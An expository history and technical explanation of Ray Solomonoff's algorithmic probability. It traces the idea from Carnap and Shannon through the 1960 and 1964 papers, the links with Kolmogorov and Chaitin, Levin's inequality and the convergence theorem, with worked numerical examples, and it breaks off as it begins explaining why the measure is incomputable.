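# Ray Solomonoff's algorithmic probability as a foundation for general artificial intelligence

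## The search for a general method of prediction, 1942 to 1960

In 1960, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) proposed that one rule could supply the starting probabilities for every prediction problem. Under this rule, the probability of some data is the chance that a universal computer, one that can run any program, prints them when fed random bits. Solomonoff later called this algorithmic probability. Data that a short program can print are more likely than data that only long programs can print.

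Statisticians had never agreed on how to choose probabilities before any data come in. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi regards this choice as arguably a central problem of artificial intelligence and statistics. He credits Solomonoff with the partial answer that a single universal distribution can replace any computable one and give almost the same predictions, but notes that no program can calculate the universal distribution exactly.

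In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, a memoir of her husband, Grace Solomonoff (2026) dates his ambition to find a general method to about 1942, when he was 16 and had not yet developed the mathematics. He was less interested in past discoveries than in how people had made them. He recalled asking, "Was there a general technique to solve all mathematical problems?" and he wondered the same about science. He filed his notes under key letters, with TM for "thinking machine", and he already suspected that scientists rely on probability when they invent theories to account for data.

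### Induction, Bayes' rule and the prior

Induction is reasoning from cases one has observed to cases one has not. A passenger whose bus has come late on forty mornings expects it to come late tomorrow. Unlike a deduction, the conclusion is only probable, and the difficulty is to say how probable. Bayes' rule gives the standard answer. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

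Here P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone has seen the data.

The rule does not supply the prior, which can greatly affect the result. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and it lands heads on all three tosses. A fair coin does this one time in eight, and a two-headed coin does it every time. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now give the two-headed coin a probability of 8/9, while someone who began by giving it a probability of one in a thousand should now give it less than 1 percent.

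For sequence prediction, which means giving probabilities for the next symbol of a string from the symbols so far, the rule takes a simpler form. If every string has a prior probability, then the probability that x continues with the symbol b is

P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x)

With this formula, anyone who has assigned a probability to each string in advance can make predictions without stating a hypothesis. The whole problem of induction is then to choose those probabilities.

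### What Solomonoff took from Carnap, Shannon and Turing

Solomonoff learned one way of choosing probabilities at the University of Chicago, where he studied physics from 1946 and took courses with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that evidence supports a conclusion to a definite degree, and that logic alone can determine that degree. According to Solomonoff's *Notes on Scientific Method*, Carnap represented each possible universe by a long string of symbols, assigned every string a probability, and used these to compute the probabilities of continuations, so scientific laws were not strictly necessary for prediction.

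It is not obvious how logic could produce the probabilities. The most natural method, giving all strings of the same length the same probability, fails because a predictor with this prior never learns anything. Each string of three binary symbols has probability 1/8, so after 11 the continuations 111 and 110 are equally likely, and the probability that the next symbol is 1 is 1/2. It is still 1/2 after a thousand 1s. Carnap rejected the prior for this reason.

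In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) describes the alternative that Carnap proposed in 1950. Carnap's method gives equal probability to each possible count of 1s, then divides that probability equally among the strings with that count. For three symbols the count can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so each count gets 1/4. The only string with three 1s is 111, so it gets the full 1/4, while 110, 101 and 011 each have two 1s and get 1/12. After 11, the probability of another 1 is therefore 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12), which is 3/4. In general, after t symbols of which n were 1s, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is (n + 1)/(t + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession.

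This predictor does learn, but it learns only frequencies. It ignores the order of the symbols, so after 0101010101 it gives each symbol a probability of 1/2, however long the alternation has gone on. (The philosopher Hilary Putnam later built a more general argument against Carnap on patterns that such methods miss.)

Solomonoff kept Carnap's general approach but rejected his probabilities. In a 1997 recollection quoted by Sterkenburg, Solomonoff said he liked going straight from data to probabilities without explicit theories, and liked the idea of writing the universe as a digital string. But Carnap's probabilities depended heavily on the language chosen to describe the universe, and the richer that language became, the less the predictions depended on the data. Solomonoff believed his own theory solved this problem. Sterkenburg thinks that is too optimistic, since someone must still decide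 how to turn observations into discrete symbols before the theory can be applied. One sign that Carnap took notice of his student is a set of four pages of notes from March 1951, headed "R.J. Solomonoff", with calculations based on Shannon's measure of information.

Claude Shannon published a measure of information in 1948, in his theory of communication. The less probable a message is, the more information it carries. A message of probability p carries −log2 p bits, so one with a probability of 1/8 carries three. Solomonoff wanted to use this relation in reverse, to get a probability from a number of bits. If one could find the smallest number of bits, n, that will hold a body of data, then 2^-n would be a reasonable probability for that data. He called the task of finding n the information packing problem.

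If any code is allowed, finding the shortest description of the data has an absurd solution. A code can let the single symbol 1 stand for the entire data, so any string fits into one bit and gets a probability of 1/2. Description lengths are meaningful only if the language of description is chosen before seeing the data and is not tailored to them.

Solomonoff found the material for such a language in the early 1950s, when he was working in New York and had become friends with Marvin Minsky. Minsky and John McCarthy, both young mathematicians, introduced him to the machines that Alan Turing had described in 1936. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape, following a fixed table of rules. Turing showed that one such machine, called a universal machine, can simulate any other. Given a coded description of a machine, followed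 by that machine's input, it reproduces the machine's behaviour step by step, so it can print any string that any other Turing machine can print. Solomonoff remembered the translation of logic into machines as "a real revelation", but he did not use it to solve the packing problem until several years later.

### Dartmouth, 1956

In the summer of 1956 McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM brought a group to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire to discuss thinking machines. McCarthy named the subject artificial intelligence, and the name is still used. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) puts the number of attendees at about ten and notes that Solomonoff stayed all summer. Most of the others favoured programs that reasoned by logic, but the first question in Solomonoff's outline for the summer was "What is Probability?"

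The manuscript he circulated, *An Inductive Inference Machine* (Solomonoff, 1956), describes a machine that learns arithmetic from worked examples. Each example is a rectangular array of 70 symbols. In one kind, an equals sign stands beside a row such as 1001, which is repeated underneath. In another, the sign ~ stands beside 0101, and the row underneath has each 0 changed to 1 and each 1 changed to 0. After enough examples, the machine has to fill in the blank squares of a new array without being told what the signs mean.

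Solomonoff's machine works with what he called n-grams, small patterns of n symbols in fixed positions relative to one another. One such pattern amounts to the rule that if a 1 is immediately to the right of an equals sign, another 1 is below it. The machine checks these patterns against the examples and keeps those that predict well. Checking is routine, but Solomonoff thought it was hard to find patterns worth checking, so his method built new candidates by combining pieces of old ones that had proved useful. The machine then repeats the cycle on harder problems, an early form of the training sequences he worked on for the rest of his life.

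Solomonoff expected machines with a fuller set of these operations to prove theorems, play good chess and answer questions in English. The machine he had designed, he said, could "only learn the most elementary arithmetic operations". Still, Minsky wrote in 2010 that Solomonoff's ideas had completely replaced his own earlier approach of making neural networks learn.

The machine needed a score for each candidate pattern so that it could choose among them. Solomonoff called this score the pattern's utility, and part of it had to be set before any test. He later wrote on the manuscript that the model had some very important difficulties, and in 1980 he added his impression that they lay in how it evaluated utility. This looks like the problem of the prior again, since the machine could generate and test hypotheses but had no principled way to judge how plausible a new one was before testing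 it.

Solomonoff came close to a general method of prediction in a conversation with McCarthy that summer. McCarthy thought every mathematical problem could be stated as finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff objected that predicting the continuation of a sequence did not fit this form. McCarthy then asked whether people who saw a machine print the known beginning of the sequence and keep going would accept what it printed next as a reasonable extrapolation. According to Gács and Vitányi, the idea went no further at that point.

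Many machines print the same beginning. For example, one prints 01 over and over, and another prints 0101 and then 1s forever. Their first four symbols are the same, but the fifth is different. Turning McCarthy's suggestion into a method of prediction therefore requires a rule for how much weight to give each machine.

### Induction as sequence prediction

Solomonoff objected to McCarthy partly because he thought that induction in general was sequence prediction. In his Dartmouth notebook, which Grace Solomonoff quotes, he described practically all induction problems as predicting the unknown part of a large object. In 1964 he wrote that "almost all, if not all" problems in induction could be framed as extrapolating a long sequence of symbols. Carnap had prepared the way for this view by calling prediction from observed individuals to new ones "the most important and fundamental kind of inductive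 inference".

Curve fitting, for example, can be translated into predicting the next symbols of a string. A scientist has measured a quantity y at various settings x and wants to know y at a new setting. The scientist writes the measurements as one string, x1, y1, x2, y2 and so on, ending with the new setting. The unknown value of y comes next in the string, and a predictor that has learned the relation between x and y from the earlier pairs will give high probability to values near the curve. Classification problems can be written the same way, with a description of each object followed by its label. In all such translations, the string must contain everything the predictor is meant to use, including background knowledge that a human scientist would take for granted.

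The claim is plausible as a statement about encoding, since any finite record can be written as a string. But a string has an order, which many data sets lack. The order of the measurements in a curve-fitting problem doesn't matter, yet a sequence predictor may treat two orderings differently. Solomonoff came to think that unordered data deserved separate treatment. *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff* summarizes a 1999 paper on the problem, which he considered of "much practical importance" and for which he knew of no published general solution. It also summarizes a 2008 paper that adds another method for unordered sets of pairs, the natural form of data for curve fitting and classification.

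### The 1960 report

From about 1958 Solomonoff could work on induction full time. Calvin Mooers, who ran a small information-retrieval company called Zator in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had read the Dartmouth paper and obtained a government contract for what he described as "purely speculative thinking". At Zator, Solomonoff took up the formal grammars of the linguist Noam Chomsky, which are sets of rules that generate some strings and not others. Solomonoff attached probabilities to the rules, so that each string had a certain chance of being generated. Grace Solomonoff calls this the breakthrough he needed. A universal machine running on random input also generates strings with probabilities, and it is far more general than any grammar.

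*A Preliminary Report on a General Theory of Inductive Inference* came out as a Zator technical report in February 1960, with a revision in November. It went to every Air Force contractor with even a vague interest in the subject. The opening proposal is short. Fix a universal machine, and take a description of a string to be a binary program that makes the machine print it. If the shortest description of the string has N digits, its prior probability is

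P(x) = 2^-N

Solomonoff's proposal gives a program of N bits a weight of 2^−N, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin N times. This puts Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, in numerical form. A string of a million symbols that repeats 01 has a short program, perhaps a few hundred bits long. A string of the same length with no pattern needs a program of about a million bits, because the program can do little except contain the string. A continuation that breaks the pattern needs extra bits to describe the break, and each extra bit halves its probability. The proposal also gives weights to McCarthy's competing machines, and it prevents anyone from packing the data into the machine, because the machine is fixed before the data arrive.

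As a definition, though, it had several faults, and Gács and Vitányi describe much of the report as groping for a better formula. The most obvious fault is that the length of the shortest program depends on the machine. Someone could bring back the packing problem by choosing a universal machine that prints a favourite string on receiving a single 1. Solomonoff answered that any universal machine can imitate any other if a translating program of fixed length comes first, so switching machines changes the shortest length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string. Gács and Vitányi think he handled this objection better than the others. But the report's abstract, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, calls it just "somewhat plausible" that predictions will be largely independent of the machine, and then only if the sequence contains enough information.

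The formula is also too coarse. Program lengths are whole numbers, so every probability it gives is a power of two, and so is the ratio of any two of them. It therefore cannot give the sensible prediction of 3/4 in Carnap's example, which requires odds of three to one.

A related fault is that the formula counts only the shortest description. Suppose one string has a single program of 100 bits and no others of comparable length, while another has a program of 100 bits and a thousand more of 101 bits. The formula rates the two strings equally, although coin tosses would produce a program for the second about 500 times as often. Solomonoff saw this and wrote that where a sequence has several descriptions, "each of these methods should be given some weight". The natural remedy is to add up 2^-n over all the descriptions, where n is the length of the description. This also fixes the coarseness,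 since a sum of powers of two need not be a power of two.

The sum, however, can be infinite. Each of the 2^n binary strings of length n has a weight of 2^-n, so the strings of each length add 1 to the sum, and there is no limit on the length. Even the sum for a single output is infinite if the machine ignores whatever follows a working program. Adding one digit to that program gives two longer programs with half its weight each, adding two digits gives four with a quarter each, and each further digit adds the original program's weight to the sum again. In the report, Solomonoff made the sum converge by multiplying the weight of each string of length k by (1 − ε)^k, where ε is a small positive number whose value no principle determines. In 1964 he found a better method, counting only minimal codes, which are inputs that make the machine print the string but would no longer do so without their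 last bit.

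## The 1964 papers and the link with Kolmogorov and Chaitin

The journal *Information and Control* published Solomonoff's theory in two parts, four years after the Zator report. History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory* dates them to March and June 1964. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff had still not settled on one formula and presented four models of induction. Each model assigns probabilities to the continuations of a long sequence, and he admitted that he had few rigorous results about any of them.

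### Four models of induction

Three of the models start from a universal machine. They give a string a high probability if the machine has short inputs, or many inputs, that print it. The other model starts from methods of prediction. Solomonoff took every method that a program can carry out and averaged their predictions, with more weight on methods that have short programs and have predicted the data well so far. In the notation of Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, let R be a method, |R| the length in bits of its shortest program, and S the probability that R gave to the data up to now. The weight of R is then

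2^-|R| × S

A hypothetical example with only two methods shows how the weights change. One method treats the data as tosses of a fair coin and has a program of 2 bits. The other predicts that 0 and 1 will alternate, starting with 0, and has a program of 6 bits. Before any data, the coin method has 16 times the weight of the alternation method. After 0101 the weights are equal, because the coin method gave those four symbols a probability of 1/16. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is then the average of 1/2 and 1, or 3/4. After 0101010101 the alternation method has 64 times the weight, and the probability of a 0 is about 0.992, whereas Carnap's predictor would still give 1/2.

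This mixture should agree with a model based on a machine's inputs. If R gives the data a probability of S, arithmetic coding can store the data in about −log2 S bits for anyone who has R. A program for R followed by those bits is therefore an input of about |R| − log2 S bits that prints the data. The chance that coin tosses produce this input is about 2^-|R| × S, which is the weight of R in the mixture.

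Solomonoff had what he called "strong heuristic arguments" that three of the four models, including the mixture, are equivalent. The fourth model kept the 1960 device of multiplying each weight by (1 − ε)^k. He thought this model probably agreed with the others too, but was not certain. By 1967, according to *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, he had found all four "effectively equivalent, at varying levels of rigor". Sterkenburg thinks the 1964 presentation was loose enough that others had to make the ideas precise. Gács and Vitányi call Solomonoff's statement of the mixture tentative and overly complex, but add that a later theorem by the Russian mathematician Leonid Levin vindicated the idea.

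### The definition of M(x)

The definition that survived uses a universal machine U with a one-way input tape and a one-way output tape. U reads its input one bit at a time and can't go back, and once it has printed a symbol it can't erase it. It also has a work tape, on which it can move freely. The algorithmic probability of x, written M(x), is the chance that the output begins with x when the input is a series of coin tosses. To calculate it, one adds up the chances of all the minimal codes for x:

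M(x) = sum of 2^-|p| over every minimal code p for x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. As with any prior over strings, the probability that y follows x is M(xy)/M(x).

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that x0 has two minimal codes, of 5 and 9 bits, and that x1 has one, of 12 bits. Then

M(x0) = 2^-5 + 2^-9 = 136/4096

M(x1) = 2^-12 = 1/4096

If the next symbol must be 0 or 1, the probability of a 0 is 136/137, or about 0.993.

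That last step involves a correction. Suppose that x has minimal codes of 5 and 7 bits, so that M(x) is 160/4096. The formula M(xy)/M(x) then gives 0.85 for a 0 and about 0.006 for a 1, which leaves 0.14 unaccounted for. This is the chance that U, having printed x, prints nothing more because it either stops or gets stuck in an endless loop. Dividing by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x) makes the two probabilities add up to 1. Later mathematicians mostly leave out this normalisation, as Gács and Vitányi explain, but Solomonoff never gave it up.

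The definition removes most of the faults of the 1960 formula. The sum can no longer be infinite, because no minimal code for x is the beginning of another. If it were, the longer one would still print x without its last bit, and so would not be minimal. A series of coin tosses can therefore start with at most one minimal code for x, so the total is a probability no greater than 1. The probabilities are also no longer confined to powers of two, and every minimal code for a string adds to its probability. Gács and Vitányi see this as a revival of Laplace's principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to alternatives when nothing favours one over another. Carnap had tried applying the principle to strings, and his predictor could not learn. Solomonoff applied it to inputs of the same length, from which the machine produces outputs with very unequal probabilities.

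M(x) still depends on the choice of U, and no program can calculate it exactly.

### Laplace's rule, Markov chains and grammars

In Part II Solomonoff applied the models to three problems. The simplest, which he treated most rigorously, was a sequence of independent symbols, like the tosses of a coin that may be biased. The models gave Laplace's rule of succession, which Carnap had reached by dividing probability among counts. After seven zeros and three ones, for example, the rule gives another zero a probability of 8/12, or 2/3.

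Solomonoff gave a short derivation in 2009. Each possible bias p, meaning the probability of a zero, is a separate method of prediction, and he specified all the values of p to the same precision, so that they have equal prior weight. A method with bias p gives a sequence of n0 zeros and n1 ones a probability of p^n0 × (1 − p)^n1. Adding this up over all values of p, with finer and finer precision, gives an integral whose value is

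n0! × n1! / (n0 + n1 + 1)!

This is the probability of the sequence so far. If we add one zero to the sequence and divide the new probability by the old one, we get (n0 + 1)/(n0 + n1 + 2), which is Laplace's rule.

He illustrated the need for such a rule with someone crossing a street. If a car has hit this person on two crossings out of ten, the usual estimate of the risk is 2/10. If the person has crossed only twice, both times safely, the same method gives a risk of zero, which is absurd. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary accident and one imaginary safe crossing to the record, so the estimate is 3/12, or 1/4, in the first case and also 1/4 in the second. Two safe crossings are very little evidence, so the imaginary cases should still count for a lot.

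The second problem concerned a kind of Markov chain, a sequence in which each symbol's probability depends only on the few symbols just before it. Solomonoff's approximations were less certain here, but he thought the properties he discussed did not depend much on them.

Solomonoff was least satisfied with his work on grammars, where the task is to find the grammar that probably generated a given set of strings. He called his formal solution "admittedly inadequate" and hoped it would prompt someone to improve it. When he applied it approximately, the results were plausible.

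The 2009 chapter has a clearer example, taken from a doctoral thesis by Andreas Stolcke. The data are ab, aabb and aaabbb. One grammar lists the three strings. Another has two rules, which let the starting symbol S become either ab or aSb. It generates one or more a's followed by the same number of b's. Under Solomonoff's coding scheme, which uses an extension of Laplace's rule to several symbols, the list takes about 35 bits to write down and the two rules take about 21. Given the grammar, the data take about 6 bits with the list and 7 with the two rules. The list fits the data slightly better, but the two rules have a shorter total length, about 28 bits compared with 41. They also give some probability to aaaabbbb, which the list cannot generate.

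These examples show that the theory gives sensible answers in familiar cases. They are weak evidence for its more ambitious claims, because in each case Solomonoff used a family of models suited to the problem instead of considering every program, as the full definition does.

### The invariance theorem and the choice of machine

In 1960 Solomonoff had argued that changing the universal machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. This result is now called the invariance theorem, and it extends easily from shortest programs to M(x). Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U can imitate any machine, some string of c bits makes it behave like V from then on. Putting those c bits in front of a minimal code for x on V gives a minimal code for x on U. The new code is c bits longer, so its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^c. This is true of every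 code, and U may have other codes as well, so

M_U(x) ≥ 2^-c × M_V(x)

A translation in the other direction gives the reverse inequality. If c is the length of the longer translation program, the two values differ by at most a factor of 2^c for every x.

This matters for prediction because M(x) is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each symbol of x in turn. Each time a predictor based on V gives the correct next symbol twice the probability that one based on U does, the ratio between their products doubles. That ratio can never exceed 2^c, so this can happen at most c times, unless U's predictor does better on some symbols in between. If the translation program is 100 bits long, the limit is 100 times, which hardly matters over a million symbols of data.

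With only 50 symbols of data, a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, matters a great deal. The theorem allows two machines to make opposite predictions throughout a short string. After nine 0s, for example, most people expect another 0. But someone could build a universal machine that prints nine 0s and then 1s forever if the first bit of its input is 1, and runs ordinary programs if the first bit is 0. Half of all random inputs then print nine 0s followed by a 1, so a predictor based on this machine gives the next 1 a probability of at least 1/2. The machine is contrived, but it is universal, so the definition of M(x) allows it.

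Solomonoff conceded in 2009 that the choice of machine can change the results considerably when samples are small, as they often are in artificial intelligence. For a long time he had thought this dependence a serious flaw and had looked for an "objective" machine. When he believed he had found one, he realised that "I really didn't want it". He came to accept the dependence, arguing that nobody can make predictions without some prior information and that the choice of machine provides that information. A scientist who already has useful concepts can build them into the machine's language as definitions, so that hypotheses using them have shorter programs and higher prior probabilities.

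Solomonoff compared two physicians. One diagnoses patients using everything he has learned, including his own experience. The other is "objective" and goes strictly by the book. He said that as a lawyer he might prefer to defend the second physician's decisions in court, but as a patient he would choose the first.

This is a good answer for someone who has relevant experience to use, but it is less helpful to someone who has none and wants the theory to provide a starting point, which was the original problem with Bayes' rule. It also fits poorly with Solomonoff's complaint that Carnap's probabilities depended too much on the language. His own probabilities also depend on a language, although the theorem limits how much, and Carnap had no such limit. According to the *Abstracts*, by 2003 Solomonoff thought that good prediction usually needs a different universal distribution for each field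 of problems, which is a more modest claim than that a single prior could serve for everything.

### Kolmogorov and Chaitin

The invariance theorem also links Solomonoff's work to that of Andrei Kolmogorov, the Russian mathematician who gave probability theory its modern axioms in 1933. The journal *Problemy Peredachi Informatsii* received Kolmogorov's *Three approaches to the definition of the concept "quantity of information"* (1965) on 9 January 1965. Two of the approaches, counting the possibilities and using probabilities as Shannon did, were already familiar. Kolmogorov's new approach was algorithmic. It measures the information in a single object, such as a particular book, by the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, without treating the object as a random choice from a collection. This length is now called the object's Kolmogorov complexity.

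Kolmogorov wanted to define randomness rather than to predict. Sterkenburg traces his interest to Richard von Mises, who had defined the probability of an outcome as its long-run frequency in an endless random sequence. Kolmogorov agreed that applications of probability must rest on frequencies in some form. But real sequences are finite, and for years he thought that nobody could say rigorously what makes a finite sequence random. By 1963 he had changed his mind, and he proposed that a finite sequence is random if picking out some of its members by any sufficiently simple rule leaves the frequencies almost the same. To make that definition exact, he needed a measure of how simple a rule is.

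Program length also gives a more direct definition of randomness. A string is random if no program much shorter than the string can print it. Almost all strings are random in this sense, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, and there are 2^n strings of n bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these strings can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

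Gregory Chaitin, an American mathematician, arrived at similar ideas a little later. According to Wikipedia's *Kolmogorov complexity*, he submitted the paper stating the invariance theorem in October 1966 and revised it in December 1968, and it cites both Solomonoff and Kolmogorov. Like Kolmogorov, he defined complexity by the size of the shortest program and used it to study randomness. In an interview with Mind Matters (2021), he recalled being fascinated that most strings have no structure that would allow a shorter program, yet one can almost never prove this of a particular string. He said that Solomonoff "was interested in artificial intelligence".

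Solomonoff published first, in a 1960 report, and Minsky discussed its findings at a symposium in April 1961. Gács and Vitányi say that Kolmogorov began lecturing on the subject in Moscow at about that time, but Kolmogorov wrote that he had reached similar conclusions in 1963–1964, "before becoming aware of Solomonoff's work". He said he had made the basic discovery "independently from and simultaneously with R. Solomonoff". The discovery was that the theory of algorithms makes it possible to define a complexity that hardly depends on the method of description. Few people seem to have noticed Solomonoff's papers until Kolmogorov began to cite them in 1968, and by then it was probably too late for the complexity measure to be named after Solomonoff.

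The name also reflects the two men's different aims. Kolmogorov was mainly interested in the length of the shortest program, while Solomonoff treated it as a step towards a prior. Vitányi calls it a "side product" of Solomonoff's work on induction. Gács and Vitányi remark that a reader of the early papers can easily miss the definition of complexity.

### All the codes or only the shortest

Algorithmic probability and shortest program length are closely related. Let Km(x) be the length of the shortest minimal code for x. It is not quite the Kolmogorov complexity, because the machine may go on printing after x. Gács and Vitányi give the relation as

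Km(x) − 2 log2 Km(x) ≤ −log2 M(x) ≤ Km(x)

The right-hand bound holds because the shortest code is one term of the sum that defines M(x), so M(x) is at least 2^-Km(x). The left-hand bound limits how much all the other codes can add to that sum. If the shortest code has 1,000 bits, −log2 M(x) lies between about 980 and 1,000.

Gács and Vitányi conclude that predicting from the shortest explanation is not very different from predicting from all of them. This is true of code lengths, where 20 bits in 1,000 is only 2 percent. But a prediction depends on the ratio of two probabilities, and a difference of 20 bits changes that ratio by a factor of about a million. In the example above with codes of 5, 9 and 12 bits, using only the shortest codes changes the probability of a 0 very little, from 136/137 to 128/129. But if x0 has one code of 10 bits and x1 has ten codes of 11 bits, using only the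 shortest codes makes 0 twice as likely as 1, while using all the codes makes 1 five times as likely as 0.

Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced minimum message length in 1968, and Jorma Rissanen introduced minimum description length in 1978. Both statistical methods choose the model R with the smallest value of |R| − log2 S, the same quantity that fixes a model's weight in Solomonoff's mixture, and discard the rest. Rissanen first limits the choice to a set of computable models, which avoids incomputability but excludes many possible regularities. Gács and Vitányi report him as saying that he built on Solomonoff's work, but Solomonoff believed that Rissanen had worked independently, after reading Kolmogorov's 1965 paper.

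Solomonoff had two reasons for keeping all the codes. The first was accuracy. If one model is much better than the others, all these methods give about the same predictions, but when several models are nearly equal, choosing one of them leads to too much confidence in its predictions. He gave the second reason in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, where he considered a machine that solves one problem after another. Sooner or later its best model fails on a new problem. A good scientist would then go back to theories that once looked second-best, take them apart and build new ones from the pieces. A machine that has kept only its best model cannot do this. He granted that for a single prediction problem, discarding the other models usually does little harm.

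## The proof that it works and the proof that it cannot be computed

In 1964 Solomonoff had examples and heuristic arguments for M(x), but no proof that it predicts well. The inequality behind the later proof came from Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, in about 1970. According to Gács and Vitányi, Levin heard of Solomonoff's work from Kolmogorov and found its informal style difficult. He arrived at his own version of M while studying complexity and randomness.

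### Levin's inequality

Levin proved that M is at least a fixed fraction of every computable probability distribution. For each such distribution P there is a positive constant c, the same for every string x, such that

M(x) ≥ c × P(x)

The size of c depends on how long a description P needs. Suppose P belongs to a computable source, meaning that some program can calculate the probability of each next symbol. A program can then turn coin tosses into data with those probabilities. For instance, to print a 1 with probability 3/4, it uses two tosses and prints a 0 only if both are tails. If this program has k bits, a random input to the reference machine U has probability 2^-k of starting with it, and U's output then has probability P(x) of starting with x. Other inputs may also produce x, so M(x) is at least 2^-k × P(x).

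A source that prints 01 over and over might have a 20-bit program. P(x) is 1 for every string that the source prints, so M(x) is at least 2^-20, about one in a million, however long x becomes. Since M(x) is the product of M's next-symbol probabilities, at most 131 of them can be 0.9 or less.

The inequality holds regardless of where the data come from. A predictor's log loss is the sum of −log2 of the probabilities it gave to the symbols that occurred, so better predictions mean a lower loss. On any string, M's log loss exceeds that of a computable predictor by at most k bits, where k is the length of that predictor's program. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the result in this form and adds that a particular predictor can still beat M on a particular sequence. For example, a predictor that always assigns probability 1 to the symbol 0 has zero loss on a string of 0s, whereas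 M has a small positive loss.

### The missing probability

M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x) because U may print nothing more after x, so M is a semimeasure. Levin accepted this, and the full version of his inequality covers every semimeasure that a program can approach through a series of increasing values. Solomonoff welcomed the rest of Levin's framework but kept normalising M, and argued about this at length with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay.

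In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff justified his normalisation on grounds of accuracy. Of the ways to normalise, his gives the largest probabilities relative to M. Larger probabilities allow a larger c in Levin's inequality, which lowers the limit on the prediction error. Gács later proved convergence without normalisation, but Solomonoff pointed out that the limit on the error was then much larger.

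Normalising also has a drawback. In about 1992 Solovay proved that any normalisation changes the relative probabilities of some continuations by more than a constant factor. Solomonoff replied in 2008 that if the data come from a computable source, the expected effect of these changes falls quickly to zero as the data grow. His *Abstracts of Selected Publications* also gives a limit for the missing probability. Its expected total over all predictions is at most k ln 2, or about 0.69k, so in the long run the two versions of M predict such a source almost equally well.

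### The 1978 convergence theorem

In 1978 Solomonoff used Levin's inequality to prove that M's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Suppose the data come from a computable source that U can describe in k bits. At each step the source has some probability of printing a 1, and M, after normalisation, gives its own estimate of that probability. The squared difference between the two is the squared error of the prediction. However long the sequence, the expected total of the squared errors is at most

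(k ln 2)/2, or about 0.35k

Hutter (2000), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets out the proof in a few lines. By Levin's inequality, P(x)/M(x) is at most 2^k, so its natural logarithm is at most k ln 2. P(x) and M(x) are both products of next-symbol probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term for each symbol. Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the source's probability for that symbol to M's.

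The next step is to average over all the data that the source might produce. If the source gives a 1 the probability p and M gives it m, the expected value of the term is

p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

This quantity, the relative entropy, is always at least 2(p − m)^2. With p = 0.5 and m = 0.9, for example, it is about 0.51, while 2(p − m)^2 is 0.32. The expected relative entropies add up to at most k ln 2, so the expected total squared error is at most (k ln 2)/2, as the theorem states.

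For a source with a description of 100 bits, the expected total squared error is at most about 34.7. A prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such predictions is less than 3,500, even if the data never end.

The theorem covers sources that mix pattern and chance. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered symbols are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered symbols are random. The probability M assigns to the next symbol approaches 1/2 when that symbol is random and 1 when it is the correct digit of π. A predictor that only counts frequencies would stay near 1/2 for both.

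But the guarantee is weak when k is large. If the source needs a million bits, the limit on total squared error is about 347,000, and since no single squared error can exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing about the first 347,000 symbols. Small errors so far also don't guarantee small errors later. Solomonoff imagined asking a system about algebra until it answered well and then switching to linguistics. Its errors would grow again, and the theorem allows this because a source covering both subjects has a longer description than one covering only algebra.

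A finite total squared error doesn't by itself mean that the squared error falls faster than 1/n, where n is the number of symbols so far, although Solomonoff often said it did because the sum of 1/n is infinite. Suppose the squared error is zero except at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it is 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The total is about 1.64, yet at position 1,024 the squared error is 1/100, about ten times 1/n, and the ratio keeps growing at later powers of two. Gács and Vitányi therefore add the condition that the expected error is "smooth". Solomonoff's conclusion follows if, for example, the expected error never rises from one step to the next.

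The theorem also leaves open how often M would be wrong if it had to guess 0 or 1. If its probabilities were off by 1/n, the squared errors would have a finite sum, but the extra wrong guesses could still add up to infinity. Hutter ruled this out. Let E be the expected number of wrong guesses by someone who knows the source's probabilities and guesses each symbol with the probability that the source gives it. If M guesses in the same way from its own probabilities, its expected number of wrong guesses exceeds E by less than

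H + √(2EH)

where H is at most k ln 2 plus a constant. If k is 100 and the constant is negligible, H is about 69. For a source that involves no chance, E is zero, so the expected number of wrong guesses is at most about 69. If E is a million, the excess is less than 12,000, or 1.2 percent.

Both results assume a computable source, and the world may not be one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, quotes the statistician Schervish's quip that nature, as far as he knows, does not share statisticians' computability restrictions. The limit on log loss avoids this problem because it holds for any data. Sterkenburg compares this limit with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method does. If every usable method of prediction is a program, M comes close to meeting that standard,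 except that it is not itself a program.

### Why no program can calculate M

Calculating M(x) exactly would require finding every minimal code for x. A program can search for them by running all possible inputs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^-|p| to a running total whenever it finds that an input p is a minimal code. The total never falls and gets arbitrarily close to M(x), so the program approaches M(x) from below.

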